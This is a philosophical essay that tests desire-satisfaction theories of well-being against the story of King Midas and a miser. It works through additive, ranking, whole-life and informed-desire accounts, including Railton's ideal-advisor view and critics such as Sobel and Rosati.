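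Midas might have wanted golden things that left him able to eat. In that case, the golden touch didn't give him what he wanted, and he scores −10 − 8 − 10 = −28. Or he might have wanted golden things only on the condition that he could still eat. Since the condition failed, his desire is cancelled, much as an angry man's desire for revenge lapses if he has blamed the wrong person. The gold then adds nothing to his score, which is −18. Or he might have wanted golden things unconditionally, although he would never have come to want them if he had thought about eating. The gold then counts in full, and he scores −8, as in the table. All three scores are below the +8 he would have had without the wish, so the desire theorist can conclude that the wish was bad for Midas without knowing exactly what he wanted.

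People often want more than they put into words. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, describe Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy. Mariqueo-Russell gives a similar account of the salted coffee. The man wanted coffee with sugar and nothing in it that would hurt him, so he didn't get what he wanted.

A desire theorist could then explain away any disappointment by adding a condition to the desire afterwards. Someone could reply that the coffee drinker had several simple desires and satisfied one of them by drinking what was in the mug. Mariqueo-Russell admits that this disagreement seems to rest on intuitions, and he prefers his own view partly because it solves the problem, which is a rather weak reason. It is weaker still for Ovid's Midas, who was delighted when an apple turned to gold, so he does not seem to have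 wished for gold on the condition that his food stayed unchanged.

### The miser

The miser is a harder case for the theory, because he wants gold more than food and drink together. Suppose his desire for gold has a strength of 30 and the others stay as they were. He then scores 30 − 8 − 10 = +12 a day while he starves with his gold, and −30 + 8 + 10 = −12 a day if he is well fed without it. So the theory implies that he is better off starving with his gold.

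Neither added requirement changes this, because he still wants the gold while he has it and knows that he has it. More information wouldn't help, since he already knows that he cannot eat. Pallies's distinction doesn't help either, because he would score zero when fed and still +12 when starving.

But the table leaves out that he will soon die. If he lasts three days, his total is +36. The fed miser loses 12 points every day, so on this theory three days of starvation are better than a fed life of any length. This is a terrible result for the theory, but it depends on the miser wanting almost nothing else. Suppose he also enjoys music and his friends, and these are worth 20 points a day whether he is fed or starving. Three days with the gold now total +96, and each day without it adds 8, so a fed life of more than twelve days has the higher total.

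His thirst would also get worse. If his desire to drink rose to 25, he would want food and drink together more than he wanted the gold, and he would presumably beg Bacchus to take back the golden touch. So the critic's example must be a man who cares about hardly anything except gold and whose thirst never becomes strong enough to make him give it up.

Such a man would be very strange, but a theory of well-being should still be right about him. Heathwood doesn't discuss a miser, but his replies about other strange or repellent desires would apply. In the case of the man who counts grass, he thinks we confuse well-being with other ways a life can be good, such as virtue, dignity and achievement. He accepts that a terrorist who loves to see children suffer is well off while getting what he wants, and thinks part of what outrages us is that such a horrible person is doing so well. He also warns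 against imagining ourselves in someone else's position with our own desires, because the other person doesn't share our disgust.

This works fairly well for the terrorist. If we set aside how wicked he is, we are left with a man who is enjoying himself. It works less well for the miser. He may be greedy and achieve little, but he would be just as greedy and achieve no more if he ate dinner and longed for gold. The starving miser and the fed one do about equally well by most of these other ways of judging a life, yet the starving one still seems worse off.

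Heathwood could reply that we are imagining our own hunger and leaving out the miser's joy. This reply has some merit, since the miser's hunger is much easier to imagine than his love of gold. Heathwood also says that, besides well-being, we want the people we love to be good and to do worthwhile things. But a friend who tried to get the miser to drink some water would do so because she thought it was good for him, not to make him a better person or to give him an achievement.

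Another possible reply depends on what kind of desire the miser has. Heathwood's later paper, *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017), distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If the miser feels driven to hoard gold but finds no appeal in it, a theory that counts only genuine attraction leaves the gold out. He then scores −18 a day starving and +18 fed, so the theory implies that he should eat. If he is truly enchanted by his gold, it counts in full and he still scores +12 while starving. This is the only miser the theory may be wrong about, but he is also the hardest to call badly off, because he is so happy with his gold.

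## Taking Midas's preference at the moment of the wish as the measure

When Bacchus offered him any reward he liked, Midas preferred the golden touch to everything else. Adding up his satisfied and frustrated desires gives that preference no special role, but some desire theorists think it determines whether the golden touch was good for him. They hold that one life is better for you than another if you prefer it.

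Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, calls this view Life Preferentism. It is a ranking theory, which asks someone which of their possible lives they like best. An additive theorist instead sums satisfied and frustrated desires, without asking the person to compare whole lives.

The two kinds of theory can give different answers about ordinary choices. Suppose you want to go cycling and don't know that it is going to rain. On the ranking theory, cycling is best for you, because it is what you now most want to do. On the additive theory, staying at home is better for you, because once you are out in the rain you will badly want not to be. Midas also fails to foresee what his choice will lead to, with a much worse result.

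### Two verdicts on the same two lives

The ranking theory gets into trouble in three steps:

1. When Midas speaks to Bacchus, he prefers the life with the golden touch, so that life is better for him.
2. At dinner he prefers the life without it, so that life is better for him.
3. These are the same two lives, so each of them is better for him than the other, which is impossible.

Additive theorists don't have this problem, because for them Midas's change of mind is just one more thing to include in the sum.

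A ranking theorist could deny the third step by suggesting that Midas at first preferred a life with both gold and good dinners, which was not on offer. This is a fair description of Ovid's Midas, but it means that he had no preference about a life of golden bread when he made the wish, so the theory cannot evaluate the wish by his preferences at that time. We could ask what he would have preferred if he had thought of the bread, but then we are no longer using his actual preferences. The reply also works only for people who have overlooked something. It does not cover a king who loves gold at thirty, knowing all about it, and despises it at sixty.

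If the preferences really conflict, the ranking theorist has to choose one time and ignore the others, or say that a life's goodness changes over time.

### Counting only present desires

The obvious choice is to judge the wish by what Midas wants when he makes it. On this version, the wish is good for him at that moment because he wants it, and his later horror doesn't count.

Heathwood (2006) gives a simple case against this measure in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. Suppose someone wants pushpin, a children's game, but will want it for only one more day and will then want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently instead of poetry wouldn't make him better off. The golden touch is also permanent, and Midas stops wanting it by dinner.

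The best defence of present desires comes from Railton's principle that what is good for you must be able to engage you. The ranking theory fits this principle very well, since on that theory the best life for you is the one you most want to lead. But Heathwood replies that the principle does not specify when you have to care. It is just as plausible that a thing can be good for you if you will care about it when you get it. Midas's desire for bread at dinner is his own, so counting it does not impose a list of goods on him. Heathwood also points out that some people cannot be made to care about their own future welfare, which would make little sense if their present concerns determined what their welfare was.

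Ranking theories also have trouble with self-sacrifice. In an example from Mark Overvold, a father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He kills himself so that they can collect his life insurance, knowing that he would otherwise have had a long and fairly satisfying life. He prefers the life he chose, so ranking theories imply that it was best for him and that he sacrificed nothing. Hawthorne's Midas wanted to leave his daughter a fortune. If he had made the wish for her sake knowing he would starve, these theories would imply that starving was best for him.

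The other way out is to make well-being relative to times, so that the life with the golden touch is better for Midas relative to the morning and worse relative to the evening. This removes the contradiction, but Heathwood thinks the idea is unintelligible. We can't sensibly ask how long a life was relative to Tuesday, and he thinks we can't ask how good it was overall relative to Tuesday either. Time-relative answers would also be useless to Bacchus, who needs a single answer to decide whether to grant the wish.

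Some philosophers have suggested averaging a person's attitudes to a life over time. Midas spends far longer "abhorring riches" than enjoying them, so the average would probably count against the wish. But he abhors riches only because he has had the golden touch. If Bacchus had refused, Midas might have longed for it until he died, and the average would have favored the wish.

### When the choice changes the preference

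Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses a problem that has this structure. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that whether you marry or stay single, you will prefer the other life.

Midas's choice looks much the same if we assume that he would have gone on longing for the golden touch without it. Bykvist represents such cases with a grid of numbers, in which a positive number means that the person favours a life and a negative one that they are against it. To keep things simple, he assumes that people's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so we have to leave out Midas's happy morning. With invented numbers, the grid might look like this:

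| | His attitude to the life with the golden touch | His attitude to the life without it |
|---|---|---|
| If he has the golden touch | −20 | +10 |
| If he doesn't | +15 | +5 |

Suppose we go by the preference Midas actually ends up with. If he makes the wish, he prefers the life without the golden touch, so the wish was a mistake. If he doesn't make it, he prefers the life with the golden touch, so holding back was a mistake. Bykvist objects that on this view a life can be better for you even though you would not be better off leading it. The view is also no help in deciding, because you would have to know what you were going to choose before you could work out which choice was best.

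Bykvist proposes judging each life only by the person's attitude to it while leading it. Midas's attitude to the life with the golden touch is −20 when he has it, and his attitude to the ordinary life is +5 when he has that. So the ordinary life is better for him, even though he would spend it wishing for something else. This seems right, but it is no longer a ranking theory. Bykvist says we should stop thinking that your preference between two lives determines which is better for you.

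His argument for this doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind. Suppose Midas would rather be a shepherd than a king, whichever of the two he is. As a shepherd, he is indifferent to his own life (0) and mildly against being a king (−2). As a king, he likes his life (+6) but likes the idea of being a shepherd even more (+8). A ranking theorist would presumably say that the shepherd's life is better for him, since he prefers it either way. But a desire theorist would also naturally say that a life is good for you if you favour it while you lead it. On that principle, the king's life is good for Midas and the shepherd's isn't, so the shepherd's life can't be better. The desire theorist has to give up one of the two principles, and it would be strange to keep the one that ranks a life Midas would be indifferent to above one he would like.

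To bring the happy morning back into the assessment, we need to compare different times within one life. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the same solution to these comparisons, so that how well off you are at a time depends only on your attitude at that time to your life at that time. The morning is then good for Midas and the dinner bad, and neither verdict changes when he looks back. If well-being were relative to times, Bykvist says, we couldn't even say whether things were getting better or worse for someone.

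Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that this leaves out relevant attitudes. If you care now about what happens to you later, it seems arbitrary to ignore that when judging how well off you are now. She distinguishes how well off you are during a period, which depends on everything you care about then, from how good the period is for you, which depends on everything you ever feel about it. Suppose that in the morning Midas feels +10 about the morning and +8 about the coming dinner, and that at dinner he feels −4 about the morning and −18 about the dinner. His level of well-being is 10 + 8 = +18 in the morning and −4 − 18 = −22 at dinner. The value of the morning for him is 10 − 4 = +6, and the value of the dinner is 8 − 18 = −10. The total for the day is −4 on both measures, and the dinner is worse than the morning on both.

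But the 8 points are for a dinner that Midas has imagined wrongly. Bykvist avoids this complication by assuming that all the attitudes are equally well informed, which Midas's are not. It seems odd to say that he was better off in the morning because he was looking forward to a meal he would never be able to eat, although a hedonist could say that Midas enjoyed looking forward to it.

### What Midas's choices reveal

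Economists often use a ranking theory because they can observe what people choose. If we know which of five options someone would pick, which they would pick if that one were unavailable, and so on, we can put the options in order. But we don't learn how much more they want one than another, which an additive theorist would need to know. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* quotes a 1971 textbook in which D. M. Winch stipulates that "an individual shall be considered better off if he is in a chosen position."

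Judged by his preference at the moment of the wish, Midas is better off with the golden touch, because he chose it when he could have had anything. A few hours later he begs Bacchus to take it away, and by the same standard he is better off without it. An economist could rightly say that his circumstances or information had changed in between. That is a reason to trust the second choice more, but the standard gives both choices equal weight.

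People can also choose what is worse for them without making a mistake. In one of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you wouldn't change your decision, because you think it was right. If your choices determine what is good for you, then giving up the slice was best for you and wasn't selfless.

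The best defence of using choices to measure welfare treats them only as evidence of it. Hausman and McPherson, who deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, still think economists can rely on people's preferences when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. A doctor can likewise use a thermometer without thinking that health consists in having a certain temperature. When Midas makes his wish, he may well be thinking of his own interests, but he judges them badly, so his wish is poor evidence of his welfare. By dinner he has learned that his touch turns bread to gold, so his plea to lose it is much better evidence.

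This makes sense of both choices, but it gives up the claim that preferring a life makes it better for you. Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence we have. Midas's preference was not the best evidence, since Bacchus could already see that the wish would harm him. But economists rarely have an adviser with that kind of foresight, and a government official who claims to know better than everyone else may be a worse judge of people's interests than the people themselves.

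### Preferences about a whole life

A ranking theorist could say that Midas's wish was a passing enthusiasm, and that we should count only what he wants for his life as a whole. Derek Parfit considered such a theory because of a problem with adding up satisfied desires. Suppose he addicts you to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, and gives you an endless supply. You wake up every morning with a strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once, so your total of satisfied desires goes up, but it is hard to believe that your life has improved. You can say that you never wanted a life like that. Similarly, an additive theorist has to say that every twig Midas turns to gold makes his life somewhat better, whereas a whole-life theorist can ask whether he wants to spend his life turning twigs to gold.

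Midas's answer changes here too. He asked Bacchus for a permanent power, so he presumably wanted a life with it, but by the evening he didn't. Plant, who argues that whole-life desire theories and life satisfaction theories are the same view, describes the standard survey question, which asks people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Midas might have answered 10 before dinner and 0 after it.

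A defender of the theory could reply that people should be able to revise their view of their own past. Plant describes an old man who was very satisfied with his hard-partying student days but now thinks they were going badly for him all along. Midas could likewise look back from the woods and say that the wish was a disaster. But he now abhors riches in general, so he might also say that his comfortable years as king went badly. That is harder to accept, and if he took to gold again in old age, he could reverse that verdict.

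Plant thinks the theory has a worse problem. If you have the final say on how well your life is going, you can make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it is. Midas could have decided that his life was excellent with a mouthful of gold, and the theory would imply that he was right. Plant argues that requiring Midas to be well informed and logical wouldn't help, because Midas could still pick any true fact as his reason, such as that two is a prime number.

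The theory also leaves out anyone who can't form a view of their life as a whole. A dog presumably can't, so Plant says the theory implies that setting a dog on fire does not reduce its well-being. By the same reasoning, a dog that went hungry because Midas had turned its food to gold would be no worse off.

### Whether it matters that Midas was attracted to gold

Heathwood handles the pizza and drug cases by counting only genuine attraction, not the mere disposition to try to get something. You were disposed to give your friend the slice, but only eating it yourself appealed to you. Giving it away was therefore a real sacrifice, and an addict who takes the drug without enthusiasm gains nothing from it.

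Heathwood describes the wanting relevant to well-being as finding a thing appealing, being enthusiastic about it and tending to view it with pleasure. A Midas who asked for gold only because he thought a king ought to be rich would not want it in this way, so a desire theory could discount his choice. But Ovid's Midas does want gold in this way, since he is thrilled by a golden clod of earth.

The distinction may even make the ranking theory's verdict worse. Heathwood cites David Hume's observation that the same good can cause a violent passion when near and only a calm one when remote. When Midas makes his wish, he has been feasting for days and the gold is almost in his hands. If asked, he would have said he wanted to go on eating, but like most people he would have felt little enthusiasm for next week's bread. If we rank his two lives by what attracts him at that moment, the gold counts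 in full and the bread hardly counts.

Heathwood avoids this result because his theory is additive, so he also counts what Midas wants later. At dinner, with liquid gold in his mouth, Midas is very strongly attracted to a drink of water.

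## Replacing actual desires with informed ones

When Midas told Bacchus what he wanted, he wasn't thinking about dinner. Most desire theorists would refuse to count a wish like this one and would go by his informed desires, which we can work out in four steps:

1. Take a person with the desires they actually have.
2. Give them the facts they lack, and make them grasp the facts they have overlooked.
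3. See which desires they still have.
4. Count only those.

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass but would lose that desire if they learned it held poison, not water.

Information can correct a person's choice of means without changing their goal. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly thinks he has to leave the house at 6pm. If he learned that 6.30 was early enough, he would leave later but still want to catch the train. Some theorists allow information to change a person's fundamental values as well, and others don't. This matters for Midas because his love of gold may be one of those values, if he loves it for its own sake.

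Greaves and Lederman also explain why the information can't include value judgments. If people had to see that counting grass is worthless, the theory would rest on a separate account of what is good for them. So Bacchus may tell Midas that his bread will turn to gold, but not that bread is better than gold.

### Being told and being able to imagine

Midas only needs to notice that bread will also turn to gold when he touches it and that gold will not feed him, which Bacchus could easily have told him.

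Most people would drop the wish at once, but people sometimes choose things they know will hurt them. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, mentions a man who drinks champagne even though he knows it will disagree with him. The bad effects are "fore-seen" but not "fore-felt," so they have too little influence on what he wants now. Midas could easily be in the same position. He has been feasting for ten days when Bacchus makes the offer, and he might agree that he would go hungry but feel little alarm about it.

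Sidgwick therefore considers defining the desirable as what a person would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of what getting it would be like. With an intellectual forecast, Midas would know that wine will turn to metal in his mouth. With an emotional forecast, he would feel, before he chose, something of what it is like to be thirsty and unable to swallow.

This first definition covers only the thing desired, not its consequences. Midas could pass the test if he pictured a golden twig correctly and still liked it. Sidgwick's definition of a person's "good on the whole" adds those consequences and those of the alternatives. A man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the results of everything he could do. Midas would have to imagine life with the golden touch, life if he went home with nothing,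 and the lives that would follow from other wishes.

Sidgwick's definition includes the word "now" because, as he points out, some conduct changes what people want, so checking whether they later regret it isn't enough. A man might sink into the life of a "contented pig" and never regret it, although he could have been something better. Suppose the golden touch had also made Midas so fond of gold that he no longer minded starving. He would have had no regrets, but on Sidgwick's definition the wish could still be bad for him, because we ask what he would have wanted before the gold changed him.

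Sidgwick thought that defining a person's good by their informed desires was intelligible, and that it required no value judgments, only facts about what people would desire. But he thought it fitted common sense better to add that we rationally ought to aim at our good on the whole.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out a demanding standard for how vivid the information must be, on which the person must have experienced all the lives open to them. Someone choosing between two films, for example, needs to know what effect each would have on them, and they can find that out only by watching both. Midas presumably needs much less experience than this, since trying to eat one piece of bread that has turned to gold would probably be enough.

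In Ovid, Midas turns against his wish at dinner, when his food becomes gold in his mouth. His change of mind is the best evidence we have of what an informed Midas would want, but it is imperfect because by then he is hungry as well as informed. Hunger may make him care more about bread than he would if he had calmly imagined the same meal that morning.

### Hasty reasoning and excitement

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi describes mistakes that look more like Midas's than mistakes caused by ignorance do. He makes a person's own preferences the final test of what is good for them, but he accepts that people can want things that are very bad for them. He explains this as a conflict between what they are trying to get and their own deeper preferences.

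He calls the preferences that a person shows in their behavior "manifest" preferences. These may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning, or strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. A person's "true" preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

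Midas's manifest preference is for the golden touch. He isn't missing any facts, so giving him more would help him only indirectly. But he has reasoned carelessly, and he is probably too excited to think clearly, since a god has just offered him anything he likes. If he had waited until he was calm and imagined an ordinary day with the golden touch, he would soon have realized that his food would turn to gold. So Harsanyi can say that Midas's true preference was against the wish, and that Bacchus could have refused it without overruling Midas's own preferences.

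Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, applies Sidgwick's idea to a plan for a whole life. The rational plan is the one a person would choose if they knew all the relevant facts and had carefully considered what it would be like to carry out each plan. The person makes no errors of reasoning and is not confused about what they really want. They also don't care less about part of their life merely because it is in the future, so Midas has to give being able to eat next week as much weight as having gold today.

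Rawls distinguishes two ways a plan can be rational. It is objectively rational if the person would choose it with full information, and it then determines their real good. It is subjectively rational if they have done the best they can with the information available to them. Someone who drinks from a polluted river with no way of knowing about the pollution may be following a subjectively rational plan, and can't blame himself. Midas's wish is neither objectively nor subjectively rational. Rawls doesn't expect people to deliberate forever, since thinking takes time and effort, but a minute's thought would have shown Midas the problem with his wish.

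Rawls also thinks that people who follow an objectively rational plan do not regret choosing it, although they may regret that their circumstances were so bad. Midas regrets his wish by the end of one meal, which suggests that it didn't belong to such a plan. Hawthorne's Midas expects no regrets, but he hasn't imagined a single day with the golden touch, so his confidence is weak evidence about his rational plan.

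### Brandt's repeated exposure

Richard Brandt starts from the finding that psychotherapists can change what people want partly by confronting them with facts. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt kept only this part of therapy. Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" consists of repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He calls a desire rational if it would "survive or be produced by" this process, and irrational if it would not survive it.

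To treat Midas's desire for gold, someone would wait until he was daydreaming about it and then describe bread turning to gold in his hand. They would repeat this every day, because a person who agrees with a warning once and then forgets it might be unable to ignore it the twentieth time.

Brandt doesn't allow the therapist to rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced feelings. He wants any change in desire to come from the facts rather than the therapist's own values. Bacchus therefore couldn't use his authority as a god, and nobody could call Midas greedy. Making Midas skip a few meals before he chose would probably break the rules too, although it might teach him faster than any description.

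### Whether the wish disappears

After any of these treatments, Ovid's Midas would almost certainly stop wanting the golden touch, but it is less clear that he would stop wanting gold. Brandt's early definition of a desire for something for its own sake helps explain why. Such a desire would persist if the person put the thing's probable consequences out of mind. Midas, for example, would still be charmed by a golden apple. When he considers the consequences again, he may find the apple just as charming but not worth going without dinner.

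Information could remove Midas's love of gold, or it could leave the love intact and change only his choice. Heathwood counts it as an advantage of his own theory that it doesn't depend on which would happen. Suppose someone wants to eat a cherry pie that would cause an allergic reaction. To discount that desire, an informed-desire theorist has to assume that the person would lose it on learning about the allergy. But someone who knew about the allergy might still long for the pie and choose not to eat it.

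For Midas, however, the theorist can allow for both outcomes, and the wish is bad for him in either case. With the strengths of desire used earlier, if he still loves gold, a day with the golden touch scores −8 and an ordinary day scores +8. If he no longer loves it, the scores are −18 and +18.

### Finding a better wish

Counting only the desires that survive the process of becoming informed would rule out bad wishes, but Midas also needed to know what to ask for, because Bacchus had offered him anything he liked. Information can also give people new desires, which is why Brandt's definition includes desires that the process would produce.

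In an example from Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, information replaces a mistaken preference with an informed one. Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which would be useless against it. If he knew the medical facts, he would want medicine A instead, and Harsanyi thinks A serves his true interests. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) gives an example in which information produces a desire for something new. David, who is miserable in a foreign country, wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news on. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and with full information he would want to go to it.

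Midas might have asked for a room full of gold instead of the golden touch. Rawls holds that, other things being equal, one plan is better than another if it satisfies all the same aims and at least one more. A room full of gold would satisfy Midas's love of golden things and let him eat dinner, so if he wants both, it is clearly the better wish by this principle. He wouldn't need new values to see this, because he already wants everything it would give him.

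Sidgwick adds a reason to look beyond what people currently want. Prudent people learn to suppress their desires for things they can't get, such as perfect health or great wealth, but they still think those things are just as good. Sidgwick therefore asks what someone would desire if they thought they could get it by choosing to. A sensible king might have stopped wishing for perfect health, but it would be worth wanting again once a god offered to grant him any wish.

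### Caviar

Satisfying some informed desires would do nothing for a person who doesn't actually have them. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that he would want many different things if he fully appreciated everything there is to want. But if you gave him those things without first educating him, he might not be glad to have them. Caviar is an acquired taste, and "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now," unless it was part of training his palate.

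Griffin would want caviar if he were informed, so the simple informed-desire theory implies that giving him caviar benefits him, even though he doesn't like it and wouldn't enjoy it. This is awkward because desire theories appealed to people partly because they thought that nothing can be good for you if it doesn't appeal to you at all.

Ovid describes a similar case, in which Midas prefers Pan's piping to Apollo's lyre. Suppose that Midas would much rather listen to the lyre if he had studied music for years. If we satisfy this informed desire, the actual Midas has to listen to Apollo every evening while wishing he were listening to Pan.

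What benefits an informed Midas can differ from what benefits the actual one when the information changes what he is able to enjoy, as a musical education would. The golden touch doesn't raise this problem, because learning facts about bread doesn't change Midas's need to eat it. He benefits from dinner whether or not he is informed.

### The ideal advisor

The usual solution is to treat the informed person as an ideal advisor to his ordinary self. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, full knowledge of his body, mind, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature, together with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton calls this idealized person A+. We then ask what A+ would want his ordinary self to want if he were to find himself in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

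Two formulas, adapted from Shemmer, show the difference:

- **Informed desire:** X is good for me if and only if I would want X for myself if I were fully informed.
- **Ideal advisor:** X is good for me if and only if my fully informed self would want me, as I am, to want X.

An informed Griffin could want caviar for himself and still not want the actual Griffin to have it. Railton's example is a traveler called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and he also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what will happen if he doesn't drink them. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, because in this case Lonnie's tastes don't outweigh the dehydration.

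Midas-Plus would likewise want Midas to turn down the golden touch, so the two formulas give the same result here, but they differ on the lyre. Midas-Plus may love the lyre, but he knows that Midas would be bored by it, so he would want Midas to hear Pan instead, or perhaps to take music lessons before hearing the lyre.

An informed Midas might also choose a different wish for himself than for the actual Midas. Suppose that Bacchus offers a golden touch that Midas can switch off with a word. The informed Midas, who never forgets anything, could safely want this for himself. But the actual Midas has just made a wish without remembering that he needs to eat, and he might well forget to switch the touch off before dinner. The informed Midas would probably want him to ask for a room full of gold instead.

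Railton gives another reason for asking what A+ would want for A rather than what he wants for himself. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want any more, but he might well want more for A. For example, a warning that his bread will turn to gold would help Midas, though Midas-Plus has no use for it.

Railton thinks the advisor's approval reflects what is good for us rather than making it good. He compares the advisor to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and gives a one-in-five chance that it will decay at a certain rate. The physicist gives that answer because of how uranium behaves. Similarly, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Midas's need for food would be a reason to refuse the golden touch even if nobody had ever imagined Midas-Plus.

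Railton says a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing." He thinks people would usually care if they learned what their informed selves would want for them. If Midas became vividly convinced that his informed self would not want him to desire the golden touch, he would presumably hesitate, although he might still want it. Critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed, or that a fully informed self would always wish us well.

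### The buyer, Ovid's Midas and the miser

Replacing the buyer's actual desires with informed ones matters only on some theories. Information corrects him as it corrects Ahmed, by showing him that the golden touch is a bad way to get good dinners. On an additive theory that counts only basic desires, the gold never added to his well-being, so using informed desires changes nothing. But a ranking theory based on his preference at the moment of the wish implied that the golden touch was best for him. If the theory uses his informed preferences instead, it implies that going home to eat is best for him.

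The ranking theory also gives a better result for Ovid's Midas when it uses informed desires. Midas changed his mind between morning and dinner about which life was better, but if he had been informed in the morning, he would already have held the view he held at dinner.

On an additive theory, the wish was already bad for Ovid's Midas unless Bacchus rescued him quickly. If information would remove his love of gold, replacing his actual desires with informed ones makes the wish bad for him even with a quick rescue. On the actual-desire theory, a Midas rescued on the first evening scored +28 over three days, against +24 without the wish. If we leave out his craving for gold, he scores −18 + 18 + 18 = +18 with the wish and +54 without it. His happy morning before dinner also drops from +2.5 to zero. These verdicts are tidier, but they give no weight to the longing for gold that the actual Midas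 would still have felt if Bacchus had refused the wish.

The miser has already felt the hunger that an emotional forecast would predict, and he still wants the gold. Some of these theorists could still examine where his desire came from. Rawls thinks that some wants are excessive because they began as an overreaction to severe deprivation, and that they may weaken once people understand this. A miser who grew up in poverty might then want the gold a little less. Harsanyi would also discount the desire if it were a compulsion, like a neurotic's repeated hand-washing.

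If the desire survives all this, Brandt counts it as rational, even if the only reason is that the miser learned it so early in life that no facts can shift it. Sennett objects that by this standard an alcoholic's desire to drink may be rational too, and suggests a third category of "non-rational" desires, which information neither weakens nor strengthens. The miser's love of gold would fit this category, but that leaves open whether satisfying it is good for him.

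The ideal advisor may not help either, since Miser-Plus probably loves gold too. Railton accepts that some people might by nature need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish, and he would rather criticize such desires as immoral or philistine than say that satisfying them could never be good for anyone.

Information could still help the miser by leading him to a better wish. A room full of gold with ordinary dinners would score 30 + 8 + 10 = +48 a day, compared with +12 while starving, and he would survive. The critic therefore has to suppose that Bacchus offers him only the golden touch, or that he wants his bread itself to be gold. In either case, replacing his actual desires with informed ones changes nothing, and the desire-satisfaction account still implies that he is better off starving.

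## Checking whether informed desires give the right answer

An informed Midas would turn down the golden touch, so a theory that counts informed desires gives the right answer about him. But his case is easy, and the theory must also work for harder choices and reach its answers in a way that a desire theorist can accept. Critics doubt that it meets either of these requirements.

### Comparing all the lives a person could lead

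On the strictest informed-desire theories, your informed self knows what every life open to you would be like. In 1994 Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could know this. In outline, the argument is:

1. To tell which life is best for you, your informed self has to know what it is like to live each of them.
2. Reading about the lives isn't enough, because some experiences teach you things that no description could.
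3. So your informed self has to live all the lives, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting each one before starting the next.
4. Someone who remembers the earlier lives will experience some of the later ones wrongly.
5. Someone who forgets will experience each life correctly, but when all the memories come back, they will include conflicting opinions about which life is best.
6. Either way, no single informed self can rank the lives.

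Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses first kisses to illustrate the problem with remembering other experiences. Someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a first kiss would have been like. Similarly, a king who has handled gold all his life can't easily find out how the world seems to a shepherd who has never seen gold. He could find out if he first forgot being king. But once his memory returned, he would have both the shepherd's tastes and the king's, and it isn't clear which he should use to choose between the two lives.

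*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts from choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in business and one in the arts. Norlin (1995) explains in a review why these choices are harder than choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. You have to be sensitive to begin with to fully appreciate the sympathetic life, and fairly insensitive to fully appreciate the obtuse one. Rosati thinks an advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change so much from one to the other that the advisor would have no personality left with which to prefer either.

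Informed-desire theories appeal to people partly because they think a person's good must be able to motivate that person, and partly because they think better-informed motivations are an improvement. In a related objection, Loeb argues that no single theory fits both ideas. The more someone learns, the less their desires may have to do with the person they were before. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. We can learn very little about what would be good for the laborer from the informed self's desire for a hard problem.

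Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that a fully informed person is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. A defender could also accept that some lives have no ranking. If you would recommend the priesthood after one way of becoming informed and the theater after another, perhaps neither life is better for you. This seems reasonable for careers, where people often feel there is no right answer.

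Midas's choice is much simpler than these. He doesn't have to become a different sort of person to appreciate what it is like to bite into a loaf and find metal. But a full-information theorist can't dismiss the problem on that ground. If "good for Midas" means "what a fully informed Midas would want," and there couldn't be a fully informed Midas, the theory gives no answer even about bread. Midas can work out whether the golden touch was worse than going home with nothing by comparing two fairly similar lives. But Bacchus offered him anything he liked, and to work out the best possible wish he might have to compare being a king with being a poet, a shepherd or a god.

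The obvious reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require people to know everything about their options. A theorist could instead require them to know everything they are capable of knowing. Others have required still less. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately.

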